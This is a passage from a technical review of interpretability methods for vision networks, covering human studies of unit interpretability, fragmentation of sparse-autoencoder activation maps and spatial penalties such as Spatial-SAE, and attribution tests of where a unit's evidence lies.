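| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points | 0.01 |

These differences are larger than they look, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. If people know the answer in a share k of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. By this formula, people in the second experiment would have known the answer in 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with dictionary units.

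Matching the categories nearly doubled the advantage of dictionary units in ResNet50, possibly because participants had relied on categories more often when the neuron was hard to understand. But the two experiments had different participants, so part of the change could be chance.

People's accuracy with dictionary units rose with layer depth, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The contrast is only suggestive in VGG16, because 80 units per condition are too few to distinguish 0.38 from 0.24.

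The choice of unit also affected whether one network looked easier to understand than the other. With dictionary units, people did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but with neurons there was no significant difference. A study that tests only neurons could therefore underrate a network whose features are spread across many neurons.

It is unclear how far this result applies to SAEs, because an SAE learns one dictionary for a whole layer, while these components came from images already selected for activating one neuron. The direction of the result does, however, agree with the blind ratings of SAE latents and neurons mentioned earlier.

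The experiments provide little evidence about localisation, because participants saw whole images with no regions marked. In one trial, the correct answer was a picture of a yellow tram. A participant could get it right whether the unit responded to the tram's colour, its windows or the wires above it.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested location directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. They used InceptionV1 channels as units and averaged each channel's activation over all positions.

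Each trial used two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit. A uniformly coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels covered part of each copy. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other it was where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose which copy activated the unit more. Anyone who knows what the unit responds to, and can find it in the photograph, should pick the copy where it is still visible.

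Five groups of 50 people saw different reference images, and two of the researchers did the same trials as experts.

| Reference images | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Images synthesised to excite the unit | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that strongly activate it | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important square | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

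The reference images helped only slightly. Participants who saw none were right 60% of the time, presumably because they guessed that the unit responded to something prominent. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the copy where the square covered the more uniform area. Participants with reference images did only three or four percentage points better than these rules, neither of which uses any information about the unit.

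The low scores seem more likely to be due to some units being hard to understand than to carelessness, since the experts did only slightly better. People did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were close to chance on many others. They also tended to do better when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more.

The blurred photographs are the closest match to CFM's focus regions, because they show people which part of each reference image matters most. Accuracy was no higher with them than with ordinary photographs, so seeing where a unit's evidence lies in nine images apparently did little to help people find it in a tenth. This is a reason to be cautious about rating studies, because regions can look alike to people who still can't predict where the unit will respond next. However, the units here were ordinary channels, many of them probably polysemantic,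 and SAE latents might be easier to predict.

Participants may also have relied on what stands out in a picture. Those who had seen photographs as references agreed more with a model that predicts where people look (Cohen's kappa of 0.40) than with each other (0.33). Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Of the four claims at the start, this task tests the one about evidence, because it measures which pixels the unit needs. Those pixels can lie outside the patches that are bright on the unit's map. The square is too large to test fine detail. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, it covers 16% of the area, enough to hide most of a dog's head along with the eye.

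### What top-activating images leave out

All these studies drew their examples from the top of a unit's activation range. CFM's raters saw the top five images. Colin and colleagues drew their neuron examples at random from the top 0.3% (150) of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

Showing raters only the images that activate a unit most strongly can make it look more selective than it is. Suppose a latent is active in 2,000 images. The top 100 show dogs, and the other 1,900 show carpets, bread and sand. Raters who see only the top images will think it is a dog latent. Network Dissection's single labels had a similar weakness.

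It is just as easy to choose a label that is too broad. Suppose another latent is active in only 100 images, all of spaniels, in a dataset with 6,000 pictures of dogs. "Dog" correctly describes its top images, but 98% of the dogs don't activate it.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, describe the problem as measuring only recall. They treat a description such as "dog" as a prediction of when the unit will activate. Recall is then the share of strongly activating images that the description fits. Recall leaves out weaker activations and images that fit the description but don't activate the unit.

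A unit's patch-level maps can also be compact on the images that activate it most and scattered on other images. Raters who see only top-activating images may therefore see only the unit's best maps.

Focusing on strong activations may also make sense, because Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that transformers concentrate the most reliable evidence for a concept in a small set of highly activated tokens. If the same is true of SAE latents, many weak activations may be noise, which would justify a higher threshold for the maps. Every map should then use that threshold, including those used to compute mask scores. Researchers would still need to check images that show the same kind of thing but don't activate the unit.

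### Sampling the whole activation range

The obvious solution is to show raters images from the whole dataset, but this is expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a cheaper way and used it to test automatically generated descriptions of neurons, such as "lizard". Raters see a description and 15 images, and select the images that contain what it describes.

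The score is the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the described thing, over all N images:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the unit's activation on image i, and $\bar{c}_i$ records whether the described thing is present. Both are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A description gets a high score only if the unit is active when the thing is present and inactive when it is absent. Labelling all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one description would cost about $600.

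A small random sample won't work, because most things appear in only a small fraction of the images. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, a random sample of 180 will contain no lizards about five times in six.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore sample some images more often than others. The formula is an average of products, and the most useful images are those where the product is large, whether positive or negative. The activations are known in advance, but the labels aren't, so SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, provides a rough guess. The probability of choosing an image is

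$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

where $q_{\text{SigLIP}}$ favours images with large estimated products and p gives every image the same chance.

Each image gets a weight of p(x)/q(x) to correct for the uneven sampling, so an image 100 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts for a hundredth as much. The random component gives images that SigLIP misjudges a chance of being chosen and prevents any weight from exceeding five. This method needed about a thirteenth as many images as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

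### Correcting for rater error

Raters' mistakes matter most for rare things. In a test with known ImageNet labels, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that a rater gives the wrong answer for about 23% of images. At that rate, if something is present in 5% of images, 3.9% of all answers will be a correct "yes" and 21.9% will be a wrong "yes", so about 85% of the "yes" answers will be wrong.

Taking a majority vote among three raters helps less than one might expect. Oikarinen and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the thing is present. If a of m raters say yes, the error rate is η and the probability before any ratings is β, then

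$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a}}{\beta(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a} + (1-\beta)\eta^a(1-\eta)^{m-a}}$$

With an error rate of 23% and a prior probability of 5%, two "yes" answers out of three give only a 15% probability that the thing is present, although a majority vote would count it as present. Three out of three give 66%. Combining answers this way needed about a third as many ratings per image. It assumes that every rater is equally reliable on every image, which can't be quite right. The error rate was 13% in an earlier test with five neurons, so it probably depends on what people are looking for.

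SigLIP can also supply the prior probability for each image. This makes the score more accurate for a given budget, but the score then depends partly on what SigLIP recognises and not only on human ratings, much as the C²-score depends on DINOv2.

The final study covered 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, with five descriptions for each. Three raters labelled 180 images per description. At $0.004 per answer, the labels cost $2.16 per description and $2,160 in total. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that random sampling with majority votes would have cost about $90,000 to reach the same accuracy.

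Their tests suggest that, on this budget, the estimated correlation is still typically off by about 20% with SigLIP's prior and 25% with a fixed prior. SigLIP's labels alone had an error only about 15% higher than the human study's. Human raters may therefore add little to a quick comparison between methods, but they are still needed to check whether SigLIP can be trusted on a new kind of image.

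The raters often disagreed. In the test with known labels, agreement beyond chance was about 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 when three of the researchers rated images. In the main study it was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer, partly because some descriptions were vague. CFM's annotators came from the same website and met almost identical entry requirements, so their ratings may well contain similar noise, although judging consistency is a different task from looking for a described object such as a lizard.

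The best method's descriptions had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on top-activating images, according to Oikarinen and colleagues. The resulting descriptions were often too specific to fit weaker activations. The best method was the only one designed to describe the whole range of activations.

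A correlation of 0.2 doesn't show that the neurons are incoherent, because a neuron could respond reliably to something that the automatic methods failed to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that scoring a unit through a written explanation makes it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the unit. A yes-or-no label also can't reproduce differences in activation between two images that both get a yes.

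These results don't show whether activations localise image regions, because the raters labelled whole images. For the transformer, the study used only the neurons' activations on the class token, which has no spatial map. But the sampling method would work equally well for regions if researchers sampled patches instead of images and asked whether each patch shows the thing described.

### A study of coherence and extent

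A study could test whether a unit marks the same kind of thing across images and whether its map covers the right area. It would need two tasks with separate groups of participants. The units could be 200 latents from CFM, 200 from PatchSAE and 200 of CLIP's own neurons, sampled without regard to how interpretable they look.

The first task would test coherence. Participants see nine images drawn from the unit's whole activation range, with its active regions marked. They then see two copies of a new image, one with the unit's own map and one with the map of another unit that is active on a similar number of patches in that image. They choose the map that fits the nine examples. Because both options show the same photograph, participants can't choose correctly just by recognising its subject. Another group does the task with no regions marked on the nine examples. If they do equally well,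 people weren't using the marked regions.

The second task would test extent. Participants would see the same nine marked examples, followed by a new image with no map. They would click on every patch that shows the same kind of thing, or say that there is none. The researchers would calculate the precision and recall of the unit's map against these patches. Some of the new images should contain the thing but leave the unit inactive, since leaving such images out would inflate recall. SigLIP could help find them, and weighting the images would correct for the uneven sampling.

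People won't always agree on which patches to click, so several should mark each image. Their agreement sets a realistic maximum for the map's score. If two people's selections typically have an IoU of 0.7, a map that reaches 0.65 is doing well. The raters and the map use the same grid, so the map's coarseness doesn't lower its score.

Artificial units made from PartImageNet's masks could be used to test whether the second task works. One unit could mark every animal's whole head, another a random half of each head, and a third the whole head with a border of background. If the task works, the half-heads should get low recall and the bordered heads low precision. These trials would also provide an error rate for each rater, so the analysis could correct for careless or generous raters instead of excluding them.

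The second task would need 54,000 responses for the 600 real units, with 30 new images per unit and three people per image. Clicking on patches takes longer than choosing a score, so a fair rate might be 20 cents per response, twice what CFM's annotators earned per question. That comes to $10,800 before the website's fees.

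## Why do the maps break up, and can training make them whole?

The maps of SAE latents are often broken up. A latent for ceilings may be active over most of a ceiling but leave holes where other latents are active instead, so similar neighbouring patches get different codes. Mencattini and colleagues call this fragmentation, and show that it occurs even in large uniform areas such as ceilings, water and grass.

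Suppose a ceiling covers 60 patches, and three latents are active on 35, 15 and 10 of them and nowhere else. The best of the three has perfect precision, but its recall is only 0.58 and its F1 is 0.74. Someone rating coherence could still give all three the top score, because each is active only on ceiling.

To measure fragmentation across a whole dataset, Mencattini and colleagues compared how fast the codes and the human masks change from patch to patch. They split the spatial variation in each into slow and fast components. In standard SAEs, slow variation made up a smaller share of the total than in the masks, and fast variation a larger share. The share of the fastest variation was more than four times as large in the codes as in the masks, for four types of SAE and on two datasets. Even unbroken maps would show some excess fast variation, because a mask has one value everywhere inside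 an object, while a latent's activation can vary there.

### A loss that ignores the layout

Recall that the standard SAE loss ignores how the patches are arranged. To see why, write **H** for the patch tokens of one image, with one row per patch, **Z** for their sparse codes and **D** for the decoder directions. The standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{H} - \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{D}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathcal{R}(\mathbf{z}_i)$$

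where $\mathcal{R}$ is a sparsity penalty on the code of patch i, such as L1. Now shuffle the patches, which means multiplying **H** and **Z** by a matrix **P** that reorders their rows. The first term becomes

$$\|\mathbf{P}\mathbf{H} - \mathbf{P}\mathbf{Z}\mathbf{D}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{P}(\mathbf{H} - \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{D})\|^2 = \|\mathbf{H} - \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{D}\|^2$$

because reordering the rows of a matrix doesn't change the sum of its squared entries. The second term adds up the same penalties in a different order. The total therefore stays the same. TopK and JumpReLU also set sparsity separately for each patch. BatchTopK links patches through a shared limit, but it links a patch to its neighbour no more closely than to any other patch in the batch.

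If we treat the loss as a negative log-probability, a sum of separate penalties corresponds to a product of separate probabilities, so the SAE assumes in advance that the codes of different patches are independent. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, first made this argument about language models, where SAEs assume that concepts are uncorrelated from one token to the next. Mencattini and colleagues applied it to images and tested the assumption on DINOv2. A patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than an equal number of random patches from the same image did, so the assumption is false for DINOv2.

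This explains why nothing prevents fragmentation, but not what causes it. A standard SAE computes each code from one token alone, so patches with identical tokens get identical codes. Something must reward the SAE for splitting a region whose tokens are similar but not identical.

One possible reason the maps break up is that SAEs are trained to minimise reconstruction error. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that reconstruction error and sparsity are not enough to judge an SAE, and add a measure of how polysemantic its latents are. With a fixed number of active latents, the dictionary that reconstructs best can be a polysemantic one. For example, a latent that combines pieces of a ceiling with pieces of something else might lower the error more than a latent that covers the whole ceiling and nothing else.

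Another cause is feature absorption, in which a general latent stops activating wherever a more specific one can activate instead. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numbers in text that stops activating on dates once a separate latent for dates exists. In images, a latent for dogs could stop activating on the head once there is a latent for dogs' heads, which would leave a hole in the same place on every dog.

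In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that a concept often fills a small region of activation space with two to four dimensions, rather than a single direction. In their example of a rabbit's face, the eyes and the nose occupy different parts of that region, so an SAE has to cover it with several latents, each active on part of the face. They instead group latents into blocks and limit how many blocks are active.

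On artificial data built from such low-dimensional shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for single latents of a TopK SAE. If real activations have the same structure, some fragmentation comes from drawing one map per latent, and drawing one map per group of related latents would remove it.

### How Spatial-SAE works

Mencattini and colleagues add a preference for connected regions to the loss. Their model, Spatial-SAE, divides the latents into two sets. Smooth latents represent what a patch shares with its surroundings, such as a ceiling, and local latents represent what sets it apart, such as a lamp or an edge. For each patch, the model does the following:

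1. Take the tokens of the 12 patches within two steps on the grid, where a diagonal neighbour counts as two steps away.
2. Encode these tokens, combine them using attention, and set all but the strongest results to zero. This gives the smooth code. The patch's own token plays no part in it.
3. Decode the smooth code into a prediction of the patch's token, and subtract the prediction from the real token.
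4. Encode the remainder with a separate encoder to get the local code.
5. Add the two decoded parts to get the reconstruction.

The smooth and local latents share one sparsity budget. For the TopK version, which has 3,072 latents with 16 active per patch, Mencattini and colleagues chose a split that allows 14 of the 2,688 smooth latents and two of the 384 local ones to be active.

The loss then gets a penalty for each kind of code:

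$$\mu\left[\frac{1}{c_S}\sum_{i \sim j}\|\mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{s}_j\|^2 + \frac{1}{c_R}\Big(\kappa\sum_i\|\mathbf{r}_i\|^2 - \sum_{i \sim j}\|\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_j\|^2\Big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{s}_i$ and $\mathbf{r}_i$ are the smooth and local codes of patch i, and $i \sim j$ means the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches. There are $c_S$ smooth and $c_R$ local latents, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. When neighbours have different codes, the smooth part grows and the local part shrinks. The constant κ, which depends only on the grid, is just large enough to keep the local part from becoming negative. Without it, the model could lower its loss indefinitely by inflating the local codes.

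For example, a latent might have an activation of 1 on 16 patches of a 16 by 16 grid and zero elsewhere. Counting only the four nearest neighbours of each patch, 16 pairs of neighbours differ if the active patches form a solid square away from the border, and 64 differ if they are scattered so that no two touch. Before scaling, the penalty for a smooth latent is therefore 16 for the square and 64 for the scattered pattern. For a local latent, the penalty is about 111 for the square and 63 for the scattered pattern. In a standard SAE, the penalty is the same for both.

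### Normalised F1 and region coherence

The main test used final-layer patch tokens from DINOv2 on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with masks for 150 classes. Mencattini and colleagues used one score for single latents and another for the whole code.

For normalised F1, they take all images that contain a class, such as "ceiling", and compare the class's mask with the patches where a latent's activation is above zero. They divide the best latent's F1 by the F1 of a linear probe, a classifier trained with labels on the same tokens. If the probe reaches 0.80 and the best latent 0.52, the normalised score is 65%. They average this score over the classes where the probe's F1 exceeds 0.6. Dividing by the probe's F1 adjusts for classes that DINOv2 represents poorly.

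This score is more lenient than Network Dissection's in that it ignores images that don't contain the class. For example, a "ceiling" latent isn't penalised for being active on snow in outdoor scenes.

Region coherence compares the codes of pairs of patches. For each distance on the grid, it takes the average cosine similarity of pairs in the same annotated region and subtracts the average for pairs in different regions. If patches three steps apart have an average similarity of 0.40 within regions and 0.15 between them, the difference is 0.25. The score is the average difference over all distances, multiplied by 100. Pairs are compared at the same distance because patches in the same region also tend to be closer together.

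Region coherence leaves out patches on the boundary between regions, so it can't detect errors there. Smoothing is most likely to cause errors in these patches, by spreading a code across an edge.

### What the model gains and gives up

With TopK and 16 active latents per patch, the standard SAE had a normalised F1 of 57.5 and a region coherence of 15.5, while Spatial-SAE reached 65.4 and 25.9. But Spatial-SAE's reconstructions were less accurate, with R², the share of the tokens' variance that the reconstruction captures, falling from 70.4% to 52.4%. For the other three types of SAE, the spatial version gained between 4.4 and 5.0 points of normalised F1 and lost between 11 and 17 points of R².

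Reconstruction worsened most for detail that changes quickly from patch to patch. The standard SAE's lead in R² grew from 0.11 for the slowest variation to 0.37 for the fastest. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts don't occur at that scale. This is reasonable for ceilings and lawns, but a bird's eye or a distant traffic light can fit inside a single patch.

They also varied the sparsity budget. The table shows the results for TopK, averaged over five training runs.

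| Active latents per patch | Normalised F1, standard | Normalised F1, Spatial-SAE | R², standard | R², Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.0 | 67.0 | 61.1 | 45.1 |
| 16 | 57.5 | 65.4 | 70.4 | 52.4 |
| 32 | 56.1 | 63.0 | 78.1 | 57.5 |
| 64 | 52.6 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 61.1 |
| 128 | 48.3 | 58.9 | 87.3 | 64.9 |
| 256 | 48.0 | 57.3 | 91.2 | 69.1 |

For the standard SAE, reconstruction improves steadily down the table while the match with masks gets worse. The match falls much more steeply with an L1 penalty, from 51.5 to 27.8. This fits the idea that better reconstruction can come from messier latents, and it agrees with the drop in mask consistency when CFM had more active latents per patch.

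Part of the fall may come from the threshold, though. On average, each of the 3,072 latents is active on 0.26% of patches with a budget of 8 and on 8.3% with a budget of 256. Since any activation above zero counts, many weak activations could widen a map whose strong part is still in the right place. Scoring the same latents with a higher threshold would distinguish the two explanations.

In the table, a standard SAE with eight active latents and a Spatial-SAE with 64 both have an R² of 61.1%. Their normalised F1 scores are 58.0 and 61.0, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.3 between runs. So at equal reconstruction, Spatial-SAE's advantage shrinks from about eight points to three, and it needs eight times as many active latents. Spatial-SAE is clearly better for someone who wants a short list of latents per patch with good maps, but the case for it is much weaker if the latents need to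 account for most of what the backbone computes.

The gains carried over to COCO-Stuff without new tuning. Normalised F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points, depending on the type of SAE, and region coherence by 6.5 to 9.0.

### Artificial data and a language model as rater

Nobody knows the true concepts behind DINOv2's activations, so Mencattini and colleagues also built artificial activations from 256 known concepts. They placed the concepts on 16 by 16 grids, some as smooth patches and some as small local spots, and added them together with noise. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE beat the standard SAE in 300 matched comparisons for each type of SAE.

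| Type of SAE | F1 with the true maps | Lower polysemanticity | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 85.0% | 87.7% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

These win rates exaggerate the benefit of the spatial penalty, because Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of the activations separately, while the standard SAE received them combined. No one has this separation for a real network. In another experiment, a model with the separated parts but no penalty beat the standard SAE on F1 in 98% of configurations. The artificial local spots also occupied alternating cells of the grid, a pattern that the penalty on local codes favours.

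A fairer test of the penalty compares models that both had the separated parts. Adding the penalty at the weakest of three strengths improved F1 in 91% of configurations. At the strongest, it lowered F1 in a third of the configurations that varied the sparsity and the size of the dictionary. The penalty itself therefore helps, but it can lower F1 if it is too strong.

For the real images, Mencattini and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that accepts images, rate the maps. For each class, the model saw the best latent's seven top-activating images with the active patches in red, without knowing which SAE they came from. It described what the patches showed, then scored monosemanticity and map quality from 1 to 10. Monosemanticity measured whether one thing explained all seven regions, and map quality measured how completely and tightly the regions covered it. Both scores rose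 for every type of SAE. On COCO-Stuff, map quality rose by 0.34 to 0.74 points and monosemanticity by 0.14 to 0.73.

The ratings add some independent support, since the model judged each map against its own description rather than the dataset's mask. But they cover only the latent with the best F1 for each class, at most 132 of the 3,072 latents on ADE20K, so they don't describe the typical latent. No human checked the ratings. Mixing in maps that someone had smoothed by hand would show whether the model simply prefers unbroken shapes.

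### Penalising latents that spread over many regions

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) divide each image into regions before training and penalise latents that are active in too many of them. Their backbone is Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. To find the regions, they average the attention between each pair of patches over all layers, combine it with the distance between the patches, and repeatedly merge the closest groups until 20 remain.

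The penalties count the patches where each latent is active. If latent j is active on n patches of region g, its score there is $s_j^g = \sqrt{n}$. With N latents and G regions, the two penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exclusive}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_g s_j^g\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g\sum_j s_j^g$$

Ignoring constant factors, a latent active on 16 patches has an exclusive penalty of 4² = 16 if all the patches lie in one region, and (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 64 if they are spread evenly over four. The penalty therefore discourages a latent from covering, say, both a bench and the grass around it.

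The exclusive penalty does not discourage holes, however. It is 16 when one latent covers all 16 patches of a region, and also 4 × 2² = 16 when four latents cover four patches each. Only the group penalty is lower for the single latent, at 4 compared with 8 for the four.

The main result is a higher average IoU between each active latent's map and the region it fits best. At layer 15, Liao and colleagues raised this average from 0.516 to 0.594, and reconstruction hardly changed, with over 99% of the variance explained. But the regions came from the same clustering procedure used in training, so the increase shows that the penalties worked as intended, not that the maps match objects a person would recognise. Human masks would provide a separate test.

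Another experiment switched the two penalties on and off. It measured IoU and agreement, which is the overlap between the sets of latents active on different patches of the same region.

| Penalties | IoU with the best region | Agreement within regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

Patches of the same region share fewer latents with both penalties than with neither, so by this measure the method makes fragmentation worse. Its main benefit is that it keeps latents from activating in other regions.

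The effect on coherence is mixed too. At layer 15, the monosemanticity score for images rose from 0.492 to 0.518 among latents that respond to both images and text, but fell from 0.479 to 0.441 among those that respond only to images. The image-only group grew from 27% to 58% of the latents. The average weighted by group size fell slightly, from 0.488 to 0.473.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu et al., 2026) adapted the penalties for a method that traces a model's answers back to its training examples. It replaced the number of active patches with the share of the region that is active, so the penalty for covering a whole region is the same whatever the region's size. On a set of questions about images, the share of patches on which a latent was active fell from 0.688 to 0.120. The SAE also had other new training terms, so the region penalties may not explain the whole drop. A smaller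 map also isn't necessarily better, because a latent active on a few scattered patches has a small share too.

### Are smoother maps true to the network?

Maps could look better just because they are blurred. This is especially a concern for Spatial-SAE, because its smooth code for a patch never uses that patch's own token. Suppose we replace the token of a patch in the middle of a ceiling with the token of a dog's eye from another photograph. A standard SAE's map can change only at that patch, whereas Spatial-SAE's smooth code stays the same there and can change only at the patches around it. A smooth latent's map therefore shows what the surroundings predict for each patch, rather than what the network holds there.

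Mencattini and colleagues trained two other versions that help test this objection. The static version computes the smooth code from the patch's own token, as a standard SAE does, but keeps both penalties. The convolutional version combines the neighbours' tokens using learned weights that do not depend on the image's content. The table gives the median changes for TopK over 14 matched pairs of models.

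| Change | Normalised F1 | Region coherence | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static: adding a weak penalty (μ = 0.001) | +6.5 | +2.5 | −5.5 |
| Static: from μ = 0.001 to 0.01 | +6.8 | +0.1 | −25.9 |
| Static: from μ = 0.01 to 0.1 | −43.1 | +16.0 | −27.9 |
| From static to convolutional, μ = 0.001 | −0.3 | +2.2 | −3.5 |
| From static to attention, μ = 0.001 | +2.0 | +2.7 | −2.6 |

The static version is the best evidence against the objection. Once trained, it encodes each patch from that patch's token alone, so it cannot blur activations across neighbours. Yet the weak penalty raised its normalised F1 in all 14 pairs, and by more than the later switch to attention did. The penalty must have led training to different directions in activation space, along which DINOv2's own tokens vary smoothly across objects. These directions already existed, but the standard loss does not favour them.

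The objection holds for region coherence. Averaging neighbours with fixed weights raised coherence without improving the match with masks. With the strongest penalty, coherence rose by 16 points but normalised F1 fell sharply. Higher coherence alone is therefore not enough to show that a method produces better maps.

Having separate local latents also matters. Mencattini and colleagues compared the static version, which has them, with a model that applies the smoothness penalty to its whole code. With μ = 0.001, the static version's normalised F1 was 6.1 points higher, but its coherence was 2.9 points lower. If every latent has to be smooth, a lamp or an edge can only be encoded in latents that should be representing the ceiling.

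The static version therefore seems better for studying what a network computes at each patch. Its normalised F1 is about two points lower, but it reconstructs slightly better and its maps still depend on the patch they mark. The smoothing that Wittenmayer and colleagues apply to CLIP's tokens has no static version, because it mixes patches before they reach the SAE.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to image classifiers. DINOv2 learns without labels, and its patch tokens are known for following the outlines of objects, so a smoothness penalty can favour directions that follow them too. A network trained only to predict labels may have fewer such directions. Training the static version on such a classifier, with and without the penalty, would test this.

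## Does the active patch hold the evidence that made the unit fire?

An activation map shows where a network holds a value, not which pixels produced it. In a convolutional network, those pixels must lie within the unit's receptive field, but with self-attention they can be anywhere in the image.

Ma and colleagues describe a simplified layer, without the MLP or any learned projections, that makes this easy to see. It updates the vector of patch i as follows:

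$$\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_i + a_{iC}\,\mathbf{h}_C + \sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathbf{h}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_C$ is the class token, and the attention weights $a$ are never negative and add up to one. If a floor patch attends to a face patch with weight 0.6, its new vector contains 0.6 times the face patch's vector. A latent that responds to faces can then activate on the floor patch.

The first term, which carries over the token's old vector, is the main link between a token and its own patch. The class token has no such link, because it starts as the same learned vector for every image and everything it contains about a particular image comes from the patches.

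### Tracing an activation back to the image

Kim and colleagues define the instance-specific effective receptive field, or iERF, as an attribution map for one unit on one image. For latent k and image I, the map scores each patch p's contribution to the activation $z_k$ as $A(p \mid z_k, I)$. The architecture fixes a convolutional unit's ordinary receptive field, but the iERF varies from image to image.

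The same group introduced the method in 2025 as Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), and renamed it Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE) in 2026. For an SAE latent in a vision transformer, it works backwards:

1. Choose a token where the latent is active, usually the one where it is most active.
2. Divide the latent's activation among the entries of that token, according to how much each contributed to the SAE encoder's output. These shares are called relevance.
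3. Pass the relevance back through the transformer, one layer at a time. In the attention layers, a method called AttnLRP sends it to the tokens that supplied the information.
4. At the input, combine the relevance of all the channels of a patch into a single score.

The last step uses the length of the relevance vector, which discards the signs. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues show how much such choices matter. For two patches with relevance (1, −1) and (0.4, 0.4), adding the entries gives 0 and 0.8, so the second patch ranks higher. Adding the absolute values gives 2 and 0.8, and taking the vector length gives 1.41 and 0.57, so the first patch ranks higher under both. A patch can therefore be bright in an iERF even though it lowered the latent's activation.

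For convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues instead split each activation vector into the parts that came from each position in the layer below. A part's share is its dot product with the whole vector, divided by the whole vector's squared length. If the vector (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) from one position and (0, 4) from another, the shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. Multiplying the shares down through the layers gives a map over the pixels. The map is for the whole vector, so it is the same for any two latents that are active at the same position.

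### The insertion test

Han and colleagues test whether iERFs find the right evidence by adding an image's patches to a blank canvas one at a time, most important first, and tracking the latent's activation. A good ordering restores the activation quickly, so they score it by the area under the activation curve.

For example, suppose an image has four patches. If one ordering brings the activation to 60%, 90%, 100% and 100% of its original value, the average is 0.875. If another brings it to 10%, 20%, 80% and 100%, the average is 0.525.

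Han and colleagues trained a separate Matryoshka SAE for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, each on 500 million patches from ImageNet. They compared five ways of ranking patches. One uses the latent's own activation, as anyone reading an activation map would. The others use AttnLRP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's contribution by removing patches in many combinations.

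AttnLRP had the largest area, followed closely by Integrated Gradients, and ranking by activation generally did worse across layers. Both papers plot the areas but don't give their values in the text. Attribution gave a modest improvement even for latents whose maps seemed well placed.

If the active patches held all the evidence, ranking patches by activation should have done about as well as ranking them by attribution. The gap is therefore evidence that, in CLIP, some of what makes a unit fire lies outside the patches where it is active, but there are several reasons to be cautious about the gap's size.

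An image of a few patches on a blank canvas is unlike anything in CLIP's training data. The borders between the patches and the canvas can raise or lower a latent's activation, and the blank area still contributes tokens to self-attention. Filling the blank area with pixels from other photographs would make the image less artificial.

The comparison also lacks a baseline that ranks patches by how prominent they are. In the 2021 occlusion experiment, favouring the main object worked almost as well as studying the unit. An attribution map that always highlights the main object might do well here without being specific to the latent.

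The attribution methods give different results, as they did in CBM-Bench, and the insertion test is the main reason to prefer AttnLRP. Kim and colleagues (2026) don't claim formal causal identification. An iERF is best read as a good guess about the evidence, which one can test by editing the image.

### "Three" and "despair"

Latent 14 in layer 22 is one of the clearest cases of a misleading map. Its most active patches seem unrelated, but the iERFs highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim and colleagues conclude that the latent represents the number three.

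No mask could score this latent fairly, because "three" isn't a region. The latent has to activate somewhere on the grid, but the position has no obvious meaning. The name is based on only three images, however. Removing one of the three objects, or adding a fourth, would test whether the latent tracks number.

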